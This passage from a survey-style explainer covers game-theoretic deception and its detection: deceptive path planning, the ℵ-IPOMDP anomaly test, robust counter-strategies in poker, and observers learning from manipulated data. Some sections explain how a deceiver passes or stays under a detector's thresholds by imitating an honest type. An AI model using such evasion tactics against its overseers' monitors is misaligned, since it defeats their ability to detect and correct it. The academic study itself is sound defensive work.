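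The same version has a numerical example. Two players play the game below twice. The table shows what the row player wins and the column player loses. (The original has a third row, which nobody plays.)

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 5 | 3 |
| D | 0 | 7 |

Half of the row players are rational. The other half know only how often the column player chooses L and R over the two rounds together, and they play U both times. The rational ones play U first and then D. The column player knows that the first kind plays U all the time and the second kind half the time, which is true, but she doesn't know that the second kind always *starts* with U. After seeing U in the first round, she calculates the probability that she is facing the first kind as

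(½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × ½) = 2/3

The correct answer is one half, because both kinds start with U. Her wrong answer makes her expect U again with probability 5/6, so she plays R, and the rational row player plays D and wins 7. Over the two rounds, the rational row player wins 12 and the column player loses 10 on average. She could have limited her average loss to 70/9, or about 7.8, by randomising as in the ordinary equilibrium.

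Suppose that agents feint on one day in ten, always when something valuable is at stake. An observer who knows only the overall rate sets δ, her prior probability that an agent is trying to mislead her, at 0.1 and trusts everyone. She is right on nine days out of ten but wrong about every agent on the day when something valuable is at stake. *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts* (Jehiel, 2026) explains why expectations are especially likely to be wrong in rare situations. Each situation counts towards the average in proportion to how often it occurs, so players apply what they know from frequent situations to rare ones.

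Ettinger and Jehiel (2016), in *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust*, tested the theory on people. In each of twenty periods, a sender saw whether a hidden state was 0 or 1 and reported it to a receiver. The receiver chose a number between 0 and 1 and then found out whether the report was true. Receivers did better the closer their number was to the true state. A fifth of the senders were machines that always told the truth. The rest were people who gained when the receiver was wrong and had to lie about half the time. Receivers knew this rate. The fifth period counted five times as much as any other.

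Consider a receiver who assumes that human senders are equally likely to lie in every period. After four true reports, the probability that the sender is a machine is

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × (½)⁴) = 0.8

This receiver puts the chance of a lie in the fifth period at only 0.1. A sender who tells the truth four times and then lies gets about 4.4 points over the first five periods, while one who lies immediately, revealing that it is human, gets about 2.4.

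Roughly 27 per cent of senders used this tactic, more than the share of machines, and it earned more than the alternatives. Under ordinary equilibrium, every strategy in use should have earned the same. *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2021), the published version, puts the share at about 25 per cent across several variants. It also finds that most receivers who had not yet seen a lie weren't cautious in the key period. The results fit a population in which three quarters of the subjects reason from averages.

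Only 5 per cent of senders used the tactic when the game ended right after the key period, which doesn't fit the theory because the receivers' arithmetic hadn't changed. Ettinger and Jehiel suggest that senders may be less likely to expect naive inference when the key period comes last. To apply the theory, researchers must also decide which situations a player lumps together. Jehiel notes that so far they have almost always assumed the grouping, much as researchers using a level-k model assume a level.

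### When looking is worth nothing

An observer can also ignore what she sees if she suspects that the deceiver controls it. *Deception in Non-Cooperative Games with Partial Information* (Hespanha, Ateşkan and Kızılocak, 2000) works out when she should. In its game, the defender is the deceiver and the attacker is the observer. The defender has three units to divide between two targets and can show one of them. The attacker then picks a target, and its cost ranges from 0 if the target has no units to 1 if it has all three.

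The attacker has three kinds of policy. A naive attacker avoids the target where it sees a unit. A counter-deceptive attacker goes for that target because it assumes the defender is showing a unit where it is weakest. A blind attacker ignores what it sees. If the attacker sees only what the defender chooses to show, it can do no better than to be blind and choose a target by tossing a coin. For example, if it loses 0.5 by attacking a target with one unit and 0.8 by attacking a target with two, it loses 0.65 on average whether or not the defender shows anything, so deception gains the defender nothing.

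Things change when the attacker's sensors sometimes find hidden units and sometimes miss the ones on show. Then the attacker has a reason to look, and this is exactly what gives the defender an opening to mislead it. Say the sensors find each hidden unit with probability h and a shown one with probability p. Two hidden units at one target give away their position at least as often as a single shown unit at the other if

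2h − h² ≥ p

Hespanha and colleagues call sensors that meet this condition reliable, and state that an attacker who has them can safely be naive. If the sensors find half of all hidden units, the attacker can take their readings at face value as long as they find no more than 75 per cent of shown units.

An observer should therefore ask how much of her evidence the deceiver can choose. On the grid, the agent can choose which side it is on after 13 steps by taking six extra steps. When all agents are strategic, seeing which side it is on at that point leaves her no better informed than a blind observer. The agent has much less choice over the last five steps to its goal, so an observer who can wait for them doesn't need to know any agent's level of reasoning.

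### Equilibrium along a path

So far the agent has made one choice and the observer one guess. *Game-theoretic Goal Recognition Models with Applications to Security Domains* (Ang, Chan and colleagues, 2017) solves a game that runs for the whole journey. At every step the agent moves to a neighbouring position while the observer chooses one target to protect. The observer gains d for each step the agent takes, and a further r whenever she is protecting the right target. The agent loses whatever the observer gains, and never sees which target she has chosen.

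For an agent bound for B, each step from a position x then costs

d + r · (probability that the observer protects B when the agent is at x)

Once the observer has fixed these probabilities, the agent faces a shortest-path problem in which the length of a step depends on how often she protects B there. With d = 1 and r = 10, a step has length 3 where she protects B a fifth of the time and 9 where she does so four fifths of the time. A detour is worthwhile if it goes through places where she usually protects something else. The observer can use a linear program to find the probabilities that make the agent's shortest path as long as possible.

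Ang and colleagues let the observer's choice depend only on where the agent is now, to keep the program small. When the agent is at (6,10), her strategy is the same whether it came up the middle or has just turned back from a feint. The cost-based recogniser also ignores the route the agent took. Nobody has yet settled whether an observer who remembered the route could do better in this game.

Ang and colleagues also let the observer alter the map before the agent sets out. In one example with two equally likely targets, her expected score was 30. Penalties on three well-chosen moves raised it to 43.3, and a quicker method of choosing the moves reached 40. The gain comes partly from penalties the agent incurs and partly from the routes it gives up. For an observer facing agents whose behaviour doesn't depend on their goal, changing the map may be a better use of effort than deeper reasoning.

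In newer work, the observer updates its beliefs during the journey. This work uses perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side's strategy is the best available given its beliefs, and those beliefs follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule. In the game that Rostobaya and colleagues solve, the defender's equilibrium strategy is a simple rule that needs no long memory of the journey. In their simulations, the equilibrium strategies had advantages over methods that optimise only one side.

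*Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* (2026), like the work of Hespanha and colleagues, makes the defender the deceiver. The defender knows which asset matters and spreads resources over several assets to mislead an attacker. The paper notes that earlier equilibrium work on deceptive paths covered only two goals, while its own linear program handles any number of goals on any graph. These games also measure what each side gains or loses, whereas much earlier work used substitute measures, such as how wrong the observer's probabilities are.

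### Equilibrium or an estimate of depth?

An observer who assumes equilibrium doesn't have to guess how deeply the agent reasons, but she has to know what the agent gains and loses by deceiving, and the agent has to know what she wants. Each must also know that the other knows this, and so on. Crawford points out that assuming the players' beliefs about each other already agree is a bigger assumption than assuming each player is rational.

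*Strategic Thinking* (Crawford, 2024) reports that few if any experimental subjects work out an equilibrium in their first responses to a game. Equilibrium can still predict what a group does. Camerer and colleagues mention games in which people decide whether to enter a market, and the total number of entrants is close to the equilibrium figure even on the first try. But a correct total is of little help to an observer who needs to predict one agent.

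Equilibrium reasoning also loses accuracy when agents are simpler than it assumes. The table shows how often each of three observers on the grid is right, for different numbers of feinting agents.

| Share of agents that feint | Always trusts | Always inverts | Inverts 35 per cent of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 65% |
| 20% | 80% | 20% | 59% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 20% | 80% | 41% |
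| 100% | 0% | 100% | 35% |

The last column shows the strategy from the equilibrium in which all agents are strategic. Against a mostly honest population, it misses about a fifth to a third of the cases that a trusting observer would get right.

The equilibrium observer isn't safe against every agent. If agents always feint, perhaps because they enjoy it, the observer is right only 35 per cent of the time, and only tossing a coin would guarantee it 50 per cent. In a game where one side's loss is always the other's gain, an equilibrium strategy guarantees its player a certain result whatever the opponent does. The grid isn't such a game, because extra steps are bad for the agent but don't help the observer.

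An error about payoffs does the same damage. Suppose the observer believes that fooling her is worth 20 to the agent when it is really worth 100, so she inverts with a probability of 0.35. Keeping the agent undecided would require a probability of (100 − 6)/200 = 0.47. The agent therefore always feints, and she is again right 35 per cent of the time.

She can do better than equilibrium if she knows the payoffs and the agents know her policy in advance. If she commits to inverting 36 per cent of the time, going straight earns a strategic agent 7.2 and feinting earns it 6.8. Every agent then goes straight, and she is right 64 per cent of the time. It is hard for her to stick to this policy, because once all the agents are going straight, she would be right every time if she trusted them. A program with a published, fixed policy might stick to it more easily than a guard, as long as the agents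 believe nobody will change it.

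## What can an observer do against a deceiver who reasons more deeply?

The observer can commit to a good policy only if she knows what the agent gains by deceiving. Otherwise, she has to rely on her model of how the agent reasons, and the agent may reason more deeply than the model allows. In *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2026, first posted in 2024), Alon, Barnby and colleagues ask what she can still do in that position.

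They describe agents by depth of mentalising, which is how many layers of "what the other believes about me" an agent can represent. Each depth is numbered one lower than the corresponding level in Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, so depths start at −1. The naive observer on the two-goal grid is at depth 0, the agent that feints is at depth 1, and an observer who expects the feint is at depth 2.

### Why the deeper agent is missing from her hypotheses

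In an I-POMDP, an observer at depth k has hypotheses only about agents at depth k − 1. An agent at depth k + 1 has a model of her, including her list of hypotheses. To add this agent to her list, she would need to represent its model of her, which would have to include the newly extended list. Updating that model would change the list again, and so on without end. Alon and colleagues conclude that she can't represent the deeper agent without breaking the logic of the hierarchy, citing Pacuit and Roy (2017). Adding a level doesn't remove the problem, because an observer at depth 2 can detect deception by an agent at depth 1 but can still be deceived by one at depth 3.

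Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses on the observer's list with one another, so the result won't show her if they all explain the observations badly. If two hypotheses start out equally likely, and one gives the observations a probability of one in a million while the other gives them one in a billion, the first ends up with a probability of 0.999, even though both are terrible explanations.

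The argument is sound for a finite hierarchy, but it shows only that the observer can't represent all of a deeper agent's beliefs. She may still get its goal right, as the level-1 observer did with the level-3 agent that went straight. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024), the earlier version of the paper, makes the narrower claim that she can't make "generally correct inferences". She also doesn't need a model of the agent's mind if she can predict its behaviour from records of past deceivers, and equilibrium reasoning avoids nested beliefs. So for any finite observer there can be a deeper agent that exploits her, but not every deeper agent will.

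### A deceiver who pretends to be random

Alon and colleagues show the problem in a 12-round ultimatum game. In each round, a sender receives one unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, in steps of 0.1. They split the money that way if the receiver accepts, and both get nothing if it refuses.

The receiver is at depth 0 and knows three types of sender. One makes offers at random. The other two value a deal at what they keep minus a minimum, which is 0.1 for one and 0.5 for the other. These two start with low offers and raise them after a refusal, so the receiver benefits from refusing them for a while. Refusing a random sender achieves nothing, so the receiver should accept whatever that sender offers.

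A sender at depth 1 can work all this out, and it pretends to be random. It opens with a fairly high offer. If the two self-interested types choose with a softmax at the receiver's temperature of 0.1, they open with 0.5 about 1.2 per cent of the time, compared with 9.1 per cent for a random sender. Once the receiver believes that the sender is random, the sender lowers its offers sharply. A random sender makes all eleven possible offers equally often, so it is as likely to produce a run of low offers as any other run of the same length.

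In the simulations, the receiver assigned the highest probability to the random type in all 12 rounds. It earned about 0.1 per round, compared with the 0.5 it would have earned from a truly random sender. Alon and colleagues call this the "sucker payoff".

### Checking behaviour against every hypothesis

Their remedy, the ℵ-IPOMDP (aleph-IPOMDP), adds an anomaly test to the receiver's ordinary updating. For each type on its list, the receiver simulates what that type would have done so far and what the receiver would have earned. It then checks whether the real history resembles any of these simulations. This tests each hypothesis on its own, which Bayes' rule doesn't do.

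One part of the test looks at the opponent's actions. If a type chooses independently in each round, the receiver can compare frequencies. The history is typical of type θ if, for every action a,

|F(a) − F_θ(a)| ≤ δ · F_θ(a)

F(a) is the share of rounds in which the opponent chose a, F_θ(a) is the probability that type θ would choose it, and δ is a tolerance, unrelated to the δ used for the observer's prior probability of deception. Frequencies vary a lot in short histories, so the tolerance has to change with the number of rounds.

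Many types react to what has happened before, and then frequencies aren't enough. For these the receiver simulates 200 histories per type and compresses each with gzip, an ordinary file-compression program. Repetitive histories compress well and varied ones badly. The real history passes if its compression ratio c lies within the middle of the simulated ones:

q(δ) ≤ c ≤ q(1 − δ)

where q(δ) is the value that a share δ of the simulations fall below. In this version a larger δ makes the test stricter.

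The other part applies the same rule to the receiver's total earnings R, with its own threshold ω:

q(ω) ≤ R ≤ q(1 − ω)

In Alon and colleagues' algorithm, a larger ω narrows the band, although they sometimes describe a small ω as the strict setting. The test also fails if the receiver earns too much, but they note that one could switch this off.

The receiver permanently removes a type from the list if it fails either part of the test in any round. While at least one type remains, the receiver plans as usual. When none remains, it concludes that the opponent is outside its model and switches to an out-of-belief policy, which doesn't depend on any belief about the opponent. In a game where one side's loss is the other's gain, this is the minimax policy, which makes the worst possible result as good as it can be. In the ultimatum game, it is a "grim trigger" policy, under which the receiver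 refuses every later offer.

On the two-goal grid, the compression test would catch a single feint too late. At (2,10) the agent's path is still an ordinary journey to A, so it passes this test, as it passed the rationality measure. If honest agents choose at random among the shortest paths, the compression test might flag the walk up the middle column, which the rationality measure also missed, because ten identical steps compress unusually well. But it would also flag any honest agent that prefers to avoid turns.

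### How the deceptive sender responds

The sender at depth 1 knows exactly how the test works. It still pretends to be random, but it has to vary its offers to pass the compression test and raise them to pass the earnings test.

If the receiver accepts everything, a random sender gives it 6 units over 12 rounds on average, and 80 per cent of totals lie between about 4.6 and 7.4. We estimate that a deceiver would have to give about 0.38 units per round to pass the earnings test in the last round with ω at 0.1, and about 0.45 with ω at 0.3. The sender with a minimum of 0.5 would then gain almost nothing from playing, which fits the finding that it engages only when the thresholds are loose.

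The table shows the shallower player's average payoff per round in both games Alon and colleagues simulated. The last row comes from the hidden-matrix game described below.

| Shallower player | Opponent | Without the test | With the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver, depth 0 | Deceptive sender, depth 1, minimum 0.1 | 0.1 | Above 0.1 at most settings, 0.2 at best |
| Receiver, depth 0 | Deceptive sender, depth 1, minimum 0.5 | 0.1 | Below 0.1 unless δ and ω are both 0.1 |
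| Receiver, depth 0 | Honest random sender, depth −1 | 0.5 | About 0.4 with loose thresholds, less with strict ones |
| Row player, depth 1 | Column player, depth 2 | −2 | 0 |

Even the best result against a deceptive sender is well short of 0.38. The sender keeps up the pretence by staying within the limits while this benefits it, then makes an offer that sets off the alarm and ends their dealings. With δ and ω both at 0.3, the less demanding sender reached that point after six rounds.

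Against the more demanding sender, the receiver usually earns less than if it had let itself be deceived. Alon and colleagues count this as a kind of success because the sender loses a lot too. In their examples, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40 per cent. The outcome is fairer, but a receiver that cares only about its own earnings would usually be better off without the test against this sender.

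### The game with a hidden matrix

The second experiment uses a game by Zamir (1992). One of two payoff matrices, chosen at random, applies for all 12 rounds. The row player may know which one it is, but the column player never does. In each round, the players choose their row and column at the same time, and the column player loses whatever the row player wins. Neither player learns its score until the end of the game.

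| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix 1, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Matrix 1, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Matrix 2, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Matrix 2, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

An informed row player at depth −1 assumes that all three columns are equally likely. In matrix 1, the top row therefore averages 2 and the bottom row 2/3, so the row player chooses top. In matrix 2, the row player chooses bottom. A column player at depth 0 can infer from this choice which matrix is being played and pick the column that gives the row player 0.

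A row player at depth 1 exploits this. In matrix 1 it opens with the bottom row, the column player concludes that they are in matrix 2 and chooses left, and the row player wins 4. The gap between the two players' scores averaged 7 points per round, out of a possible 8. But a column player at depth 2 recognises the trick and chooses right, where the bottom row of matrix 1 gives the row player −2. The row player can't model an opponent that recognises the trick, so it attributes these choices to noise and keeps losing.

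Alon and colleagues gave the anomaly test to this row player. With the scores hidden, the row player could use only the test of actions, and the column player failed it because no column player at depth 0 would act that way. The row player then switched to the row with the better worst case, the top row in matrix 1, as an honest row player would also do. The column player went back to the column that gives a score of 0, and neither player gained anything from the other after that.

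So the test rescued the original deceiver. The experiment shows that a shallower player can notice when somebody is exploiting it, but it doesn't show a deceived observer recovering. The column player at depth 0 can still limit its loss to at most 2 in any round by always choosing right, whichever matrix is in play.

### Why the threat has to be credible

Refusing an offer of 0.1 leaves the receiver with nothing instead of 0.1. Alon and colleagues describe the receiver as ready to "cut off its nose to spite both faces". A sender that expected the receiver to reconsider at that moment would ignore the threat. The threat works in the simulations because the switch is automatic and the sender can predict it.

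Detection alone doesn't deter deception, as the two-goal grid shows. Suppose an observer meets the same strategic agent many times, with the earlier payoffs of 20 for fooling her and −6 for a feint. While she trusts the agent, it feints and gets 14 each time. Under her model, two wrong guesses in a row have a probability of about six in a million, so the earnings test soon raises an alarm. If she then guesses by tossing a coin, she is right half the time instead of never. But the agent can now get 10 on average by walking straight to its goal, which would have earned it 0 when she trusted it. The alarm has limited her losses without giving the agent a reason to be honest. To deter deception, she would need a response that leaves the agent worse off than an honest journey does, such as closing both goals, but this would also shut out honest agents.

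### Staying under the threshold, and punishing the honest

Alon and colleagues accept that a deceiver who knows the test will learn to pass it. They cite Goodhart's law, which is roughly that a measure stops being reliable once people have a reason to manipulate it. But they argue that passing the test limits what the deceiver can gain. If the sender copied a random sender perfectly, the receiver would earn what it expected to earn, so the sender has to depart from the copy somewhere to profit from the deception.

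This reply works well when the harm builds up round by round and the victim can see it, but much less well when all the harm comes at the end. An intruder can behave like an ordinary user for a month, lose almost nothing by waiting, and steal the data on the last day. Alon and colleagues mention last-minute betrayal, citing the witch in *Hansel and Gretel*, but say only that the framework should allow for it. They also concede that a good enough imitation is undetectable.

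The other objection is that a sensitive test leads the receiver to punish honest partners, and the paper's own results show that this happens often. With ω at 0.1, the band excludes the lowest and highest tenths of what a random sender would pay, so about a fifth of honest totals fail in any one round. With ω at 0.3, about three fifths fail. The errors accumulate because the receiver repeats the test every round and never reinstates a type it has rejected. Even with δ and ω both at 0.1, the chance of wrongly condemning a random sender during the game was close to one half, and at the strictest settings it was nearly 1.

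Alon and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a degree of fit, and learning the thresholds instead of fixing them. Neither would be simple. The receiver can simulate honest types to estimate its false alarms, but it can't estimate how many deceivers it misses because it has no model of them. No single setting in the simulations was best against all three senders. The alarm can also go off because the receiver's priors are wrong, because an agent is unusually careless, or because the opponent is shallower than expected. The last problem seems fixable by adding all the lower depths to the receiver's list, as Camerer and colleagues' model does.

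*Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games* (Alon, 2026) reports that agents that reason more deeply are better at seeing through a bluff but also tend to find intentions in random or harmless behaviour. The ℵ-IPOMDP is meant to help an observer avoid both falling for bluffs and seeing intentions that aren't there. But its alarm shows only that her list is wrong, and an intention recogniser still has to work out the deceiver's goal.

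### Limiting what a wrong model can cost

Researchers working on game-playing programs have chosen strategies that do tolerably well even if their model of the opponent is wrong, rather than trying to detect an opponent the model doesn't cover.

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) began *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* by measuring how badly a player does with a wrong model of its opponent in two-player limit Texas Hold'em, a form of poker. They built the best response they could to each of seven poker programs, then played it against all seven. Scores are in thousandths of a small bet per hand, and a player who always folds loses 750. The response to a weak program called A60 beat A60 by 2,170, but lost to every other program by between 305 and 701. An approximate equilibrium strategy beat A60 by only 93, but lost to none of the seven. Two of the programs differed only in how long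 their designers had run the same algorithm, yet the response to one won 30 per cent less against the other than a response made for it.

The restricted Nash response is a compromise between playing an equilibrium strategy and exploiting a model of the opponent. The player assumes that the opponent follows the model with probability p and is otherwise free to do whatever hurts the player most, then solves the resulting game for an equilibrium. The result is an ordinary equilibrium strategy when p is 0 and the best response to the model when p is 1.

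The guarantee uses a quantity called exploitability. If v is the value of the game, meaning what the player gets in equilibrium, the exploitability of a strategy σ is

ex(σ) = max over all opponents of (v − the expected payoff of σ)

Johanson and colleagues proved that for every p above 0 there is some ε for which the restricted Nash response has an exploitability of at most ε and does as well against the model as any other strategy within that limit. The limit holds against opponents of any depth, because exploitability is measured against the most damaging strategy an opponent could play.

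In poker, the compromise gave up a little profit against the model and made the strategy far safer. The trade-off is less favourable in the grid. Suppose only the observer's guess counts and feinting carries no penalty, so that one side's loss is the other's gain. Her model is that a fifth of agents feint. If she always trusts, she is right 80 per cent of the time when the model is correct, but never if every agent feints. If she inverts her guess a quarter of the time, the figures are 65 and 25 per cent, and if she tosses a coin they are both 50. For each percentage point of accuracy she gains in the case where every agent feints, she loses 0.6 points in the case where her model is correct.

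A restricted Nash response can still earn up to ε less than the value of the game. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) studies the stricter aim of never falling below that value. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) states the guarantee as at least the value of the game in expectation, even while the player tries to profit from the opponent's mistakes. A player with this guarantee can risk little at the start. If the opponent's mistakes put it ahead of the value in expectation, it can risk that surplus by acting on its model of the opponent and still keep the guarantee.

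Both methods need a game in which one side gains what the other loses, so neither guarantee covers the ultimatum game. They also require computing an equilibrium. Jeary and Turrini point out that this is infeasible for large games such as no-limit Texas Hold'em, where programs solve a simplified version instead. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, add that when programs do this, even a strategy that doesn't try to exploit anyone may be exploitable, and they propose taking this into account when judging safety.

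The value of the game may not help an intention recogniser much anyway. In the version of the grid where the deceiver can feint without penalty, the value is one half, which the observer would get by guessing without watching.

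## Does an observer that learns from past deceptions catch up?

An observer who meets many deceivers may not need a model of how they think. If agents on the two-goal grid keep feinting, she only has to notice that the ones on the left after 13 steps usually end up at B.

Suppose the observer keeps a tally of straight journeys and feints, and learns each agent's goal when it arrives. She expects the next agent to do whichever is more common in the tally, and expects a straight journey if the two are equal. If she starts with 20 straight journeys on record and then watches 400 journeys by an agent that always feints, she is wrong about the first 21 and right about the other 379.

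*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) gives a more general result for no-regret learners, whose average performance over many rounds ends up about as good as if they had always used the best single action. If the other side uses the same strategy in every round, such a learner converges to the best response. A deceiver that never changes its strategy therefore can't rely on the observer's ignorance for long. But even the best response is no better than tossing a coin against an agent that feints at random half the time.

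The tally works badly against an agent that can keep the same tally. This agent feints whenever the observer is about to trust it and goes straight whenever she is about to invert, so she is wrong every time. After the first 21 feints, it alternates between feinting and going straight. With the earlier payoffs of 20 for fooling her and −6 for a feint, it then averages 17 per journey, compared with 7 in equilibrium.

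*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* calls a learning rule manipulable if, in some game, the other side can keep earning more than it would by committing to one strategy and letting the learner respond as well as possible. On the grid, that benchmark is also 7, so the tally is manipulable. The observer can protect herself by randomising, while only moderately favouring the guess with the better record. A no-regret rule of this kind is right at least about half the time in the long run, because either always trusting or always inverting would have been right at least half the time.

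### Four hundred encounters

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, ran a larger version of this contest. Their observer is a neural network that reads a path as a series of positions and assigns a probability to each of five goals. They first trained it on shortest paths, so it started out naive. It then faced the same deceiver 400 times, on grids of 49 by 49 or 100 by 100 cells with large obstacles. Each time, it predicted the goal from the first 40 to 60 per cent of the path, then received the whole path and the true goal and updated itself once. Cao and colleagues ran the experiment 100 times.

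Two of the deceivers, Lewis and Miller's and an older ambiguity model, used fixed methods that keep several goals about equally likely. The older model worked well at first because the network had seen few deceptive paths. Both deceivers steadily lost their advantage as they faced a network that was learning, and by the last encounter the network identified the true goal early in the path. A cost-based recogniser would have remained undecided, but the network could learn which routes each deceiver took.

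Another deceiver changed its behaviour after each encounter in response to the network's latest prediction. It also became less effective, because it was always adapting to a version of the network that had since changed. The most successful deceiver also used the results of several encounters to prepare for how the network would change next. Throughout the 400 encounters, the network gave the true goal a lower probability against this deceiver than against any other. This deceiver's paths were slightly longer and became more varied over time.

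The adaptive deceivers had a lot of help, because after each encounter they received the probabilities that the network had assigned to the goals. A real observer could keep her beliefs secret, and a deceiver would then have to work them out from her actions.

It is also unclear how much the network had to learn about deception, because Cao and colleagues describe the setup inconsistently. They write in one place that the true goal is chosen again for each encounter, and in another that the start and goal are chosen once, at the beginning of the experiment. If the goal stayed the same, an observer could do well just by remembering it from the last encounter.

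The second test was a pirate chase like Lewis and Miller's, on maps with many scattered obstacles, but here the pirate followed the network's predictions. The pirate started at a random place and, like the agent, moved one step at a time. Cao and colleagues tested the deceivers and networks as they were after 50, 200 and 400 encounters, running 100 trials for each combination with no further learning. The pirate caught every kind of deceiver more often as the number of earlier encounters rose. It caught the most successful deceiver least often at all three stages. The capture rate for that deceiver rose the most slowly, but it still rose, although the deceiver had adapted throughout the earlier encounters.

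### When nobody reveals the goal

The network received the true goal after every encounter. This is often realistic for a journey on a map, because an observer who sees the agent arrive learns where it was going. But a network administrator may never find out what an intruder wanted if the intruder gives up and leaves.

If the observer doesn't know the true goals, she could label each journey with her own best guess. On the grid, this would make her worse. She would record each feint towards A as an honest journey to A, and after 400 feints her tally would show 420 honest journeys and no feints.

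She can still count how often agents are on the left after 13 steps. Let a be the share of agents that want A, and f the share that feint, whichever goal they want. Then

P(left) = a · (1 − f) + (1 − a) · f

If half of all agents want A, this is 0.5 for every value of f, so she can never tell by watching whether agents feint. But if she knows from another source that 70 per cent want A, the formula becomes 0.7 − 0.4f. If she then sees 38 per cent of agents on the left, she can infer that 80 per cent feint. Inverting then makes her right 80 per cent of the time, without her ever being told an agent's goal. This works only if she knows a, and if agents with either goal are equally likely to feint.

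Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, study a learner who never finds out the truth directly. She sets incentives for another player and sees only a noisy version of his actions. The best incentives depend on his type, which is a single number that he keeps private. He can act differently from his immediate best response to mislead her, but this has a cost for him. Let C be the limit on his total manipulation, measured by the squared size of these deviations. Over T rounds, her total loss compared with knowing his type grows, in the worst case, in proportion to

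max(log T, min(C, T))

If he doesn't manipulate, the loss grows only as log T, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. If C grows in proportion to T, the average loss never disappears and she doesn't catch up. No learning rule can improve on this rate, because a learner who could accurately tell two similar types apart would give one of them a reason to imitate the other. A simple averaging rule achieves this rate, and she can use it without knowing C.

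Here experience replaces the revealed answer, but the observer still needs a model of honest behaviour. She has to know how an honest player of each type would respond in order to work back from actions to types.

Güçlü and colleagues also found a case in which a little manipulation helps the learner. With a cruder learning rule, her estimate averaged only 46 per cent of the true value. The other player wanted her to believe a number three times the true one, so he pushed her estimate up. With a very small budget, he raised it to about 48 per cent, which reduced her loss by less than 0.3 per cent. Larger budgets increased her loss.

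### Deceivers who shape what the observer learns

A deceiver may behave honestly for a while, as some of Ettinger and Jehiel's senders do, so that the observer learns the wrong lesson. *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026) describes a similar tactic against a program that judges its actions by the rewards they have brought so far. The deceiver first makes one action bring high rewards, then changes its own behaviour so that this action is no longer the program's best choice. The program's records of past rewards are accurate but out of date. The paper doesn't claim that this tactic benefits the deceiver in every game.

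A sudden change may give the deceiver away, but some deceivers never need one. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a defender has one guard for two targets, A and B. She loses 1 if an attack succeeds and nothing if it fails. A successful attack is worth 3 to the attacker at A and 1 at B. If the defender knows what each target is worth to him, she guards A three quarters of the time and B one quarter. Attacking either target then gains him 0.75 on average. The paper assumes that he breaks the tie in her favour by attacking A, so she loses 0.25 on average.

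Now suppose the attacker behaves from the start as if A were worth only 1. The defender learns to guard the targets equally. He attacks A and gains 1.5 on average, while she loses 0.5. If he keeps this up, she can never detect the deception, however much data she collects, because he behaves exactly like an honest attacker who values the targets equally.

Gan and colleagues prove that, in games of this kind, an attacker who can imitate any type gains most by leading the defender to her maximin strategy, the one that does best against the worst possible attacker. She could have worked out that strategy without any data, so she gains nothing from learning.

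They propose that the defender commit in advance to a policy for using what she learns. In the example, she could guard B 49 per cent of the time instead of 50. An attacker who really valued the targets equally would then attack B, so the imitator must do so too to keep up the pretence. He gains 0.51, less than the 0.75 he would have got by being honest. In randomly generated games, ignoring manipulation did little harm unless the attacker could pose as someone whose interests were exactly opposed to the defender's. When he could, the best policy did much better than taking his behaviour at face value.

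Another defence is to learn slowly. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, consider agents who value each round at a fraction γ of the one before. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the learner waits D rounds before using an observation, an agent will give up at most

γᴰ / (1 − γ)

in the present to mislead her later. With γ at 0.9, a delay of about 50 rounds brings this down to 0.05. With γ at 0.99 it takes about 760 rounds, nearly twice as many as in the whole of Cao and colleagues' experiment. The delay also doesn't help against a feint on the grid, because the agent benefits from it during the same journey.

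Learning may be useless against fully patient opponents. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (Albert, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) discusses a known result about a seller who repeatedly offers the same item to one buyer. If the buyer is strategic and patient, no policy that adjusts the price to his past choices earns more than always charging the best fixed price, because he can refuse an acceptable price now to get a lower one later.

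But Albert and colleagues show that pricing is an unusual case. In one of their security games, a defender with one guard faces one of two equally likely types of attacker. Her best fixed strategy earns 0.5 per round, while her best adaptive policy averages 0.562 over two rounds and 0.588 over five. Some of this gain may come from her ability to commit to a policy, not from learning. They also prove that learning alone can help in a broader class of games if there are enough rounds. The defender in their proof waits until the last round to use what she has learned, so an attacker who imitates another type must accept worse results in every earlier round to benefit in the last.

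### Estimating honest behaviour from manipulated data

An observer often can't tell which of her data came from a deceiver. Park rangers, for example, find traces of poaching but usually don't know which poacher left them. Butler, Nguyen and Sinha (2021), in *Countering Attacker Data Manipulation in Security Games*, study a defender who fits a single model to all past attacks:

q(i) = exp(λ · U(i)) / Σ exp(λ · U(j)), summed over all targets j

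Here q(i) is the probability of an attack on target i, and U(i) is the attacker's expected gain there. The parameter λ works like β in the goal recogniser, so a higher value means attackers choose the best target more reliably. Most attackers are honest, meaning that they don't try to influence the model. One perfectly rational attacker adds misleading attacks so that the defender will learn the wrong λ and plan a defence that suits this attacker.

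For example, suppose attackers expect to gain 1 at target X and 0 at target Y. Of 100 honest attacks, 88 are on X, which gives a λ of ln(88/12), or 1.99. The deceiver then adds 25 attacks on Y. The record now has 88 attacks on X and 37 on Y, so the defender estimates λ at ln(88/37), or 0.87, and thinks attackers are much more careless than they are.

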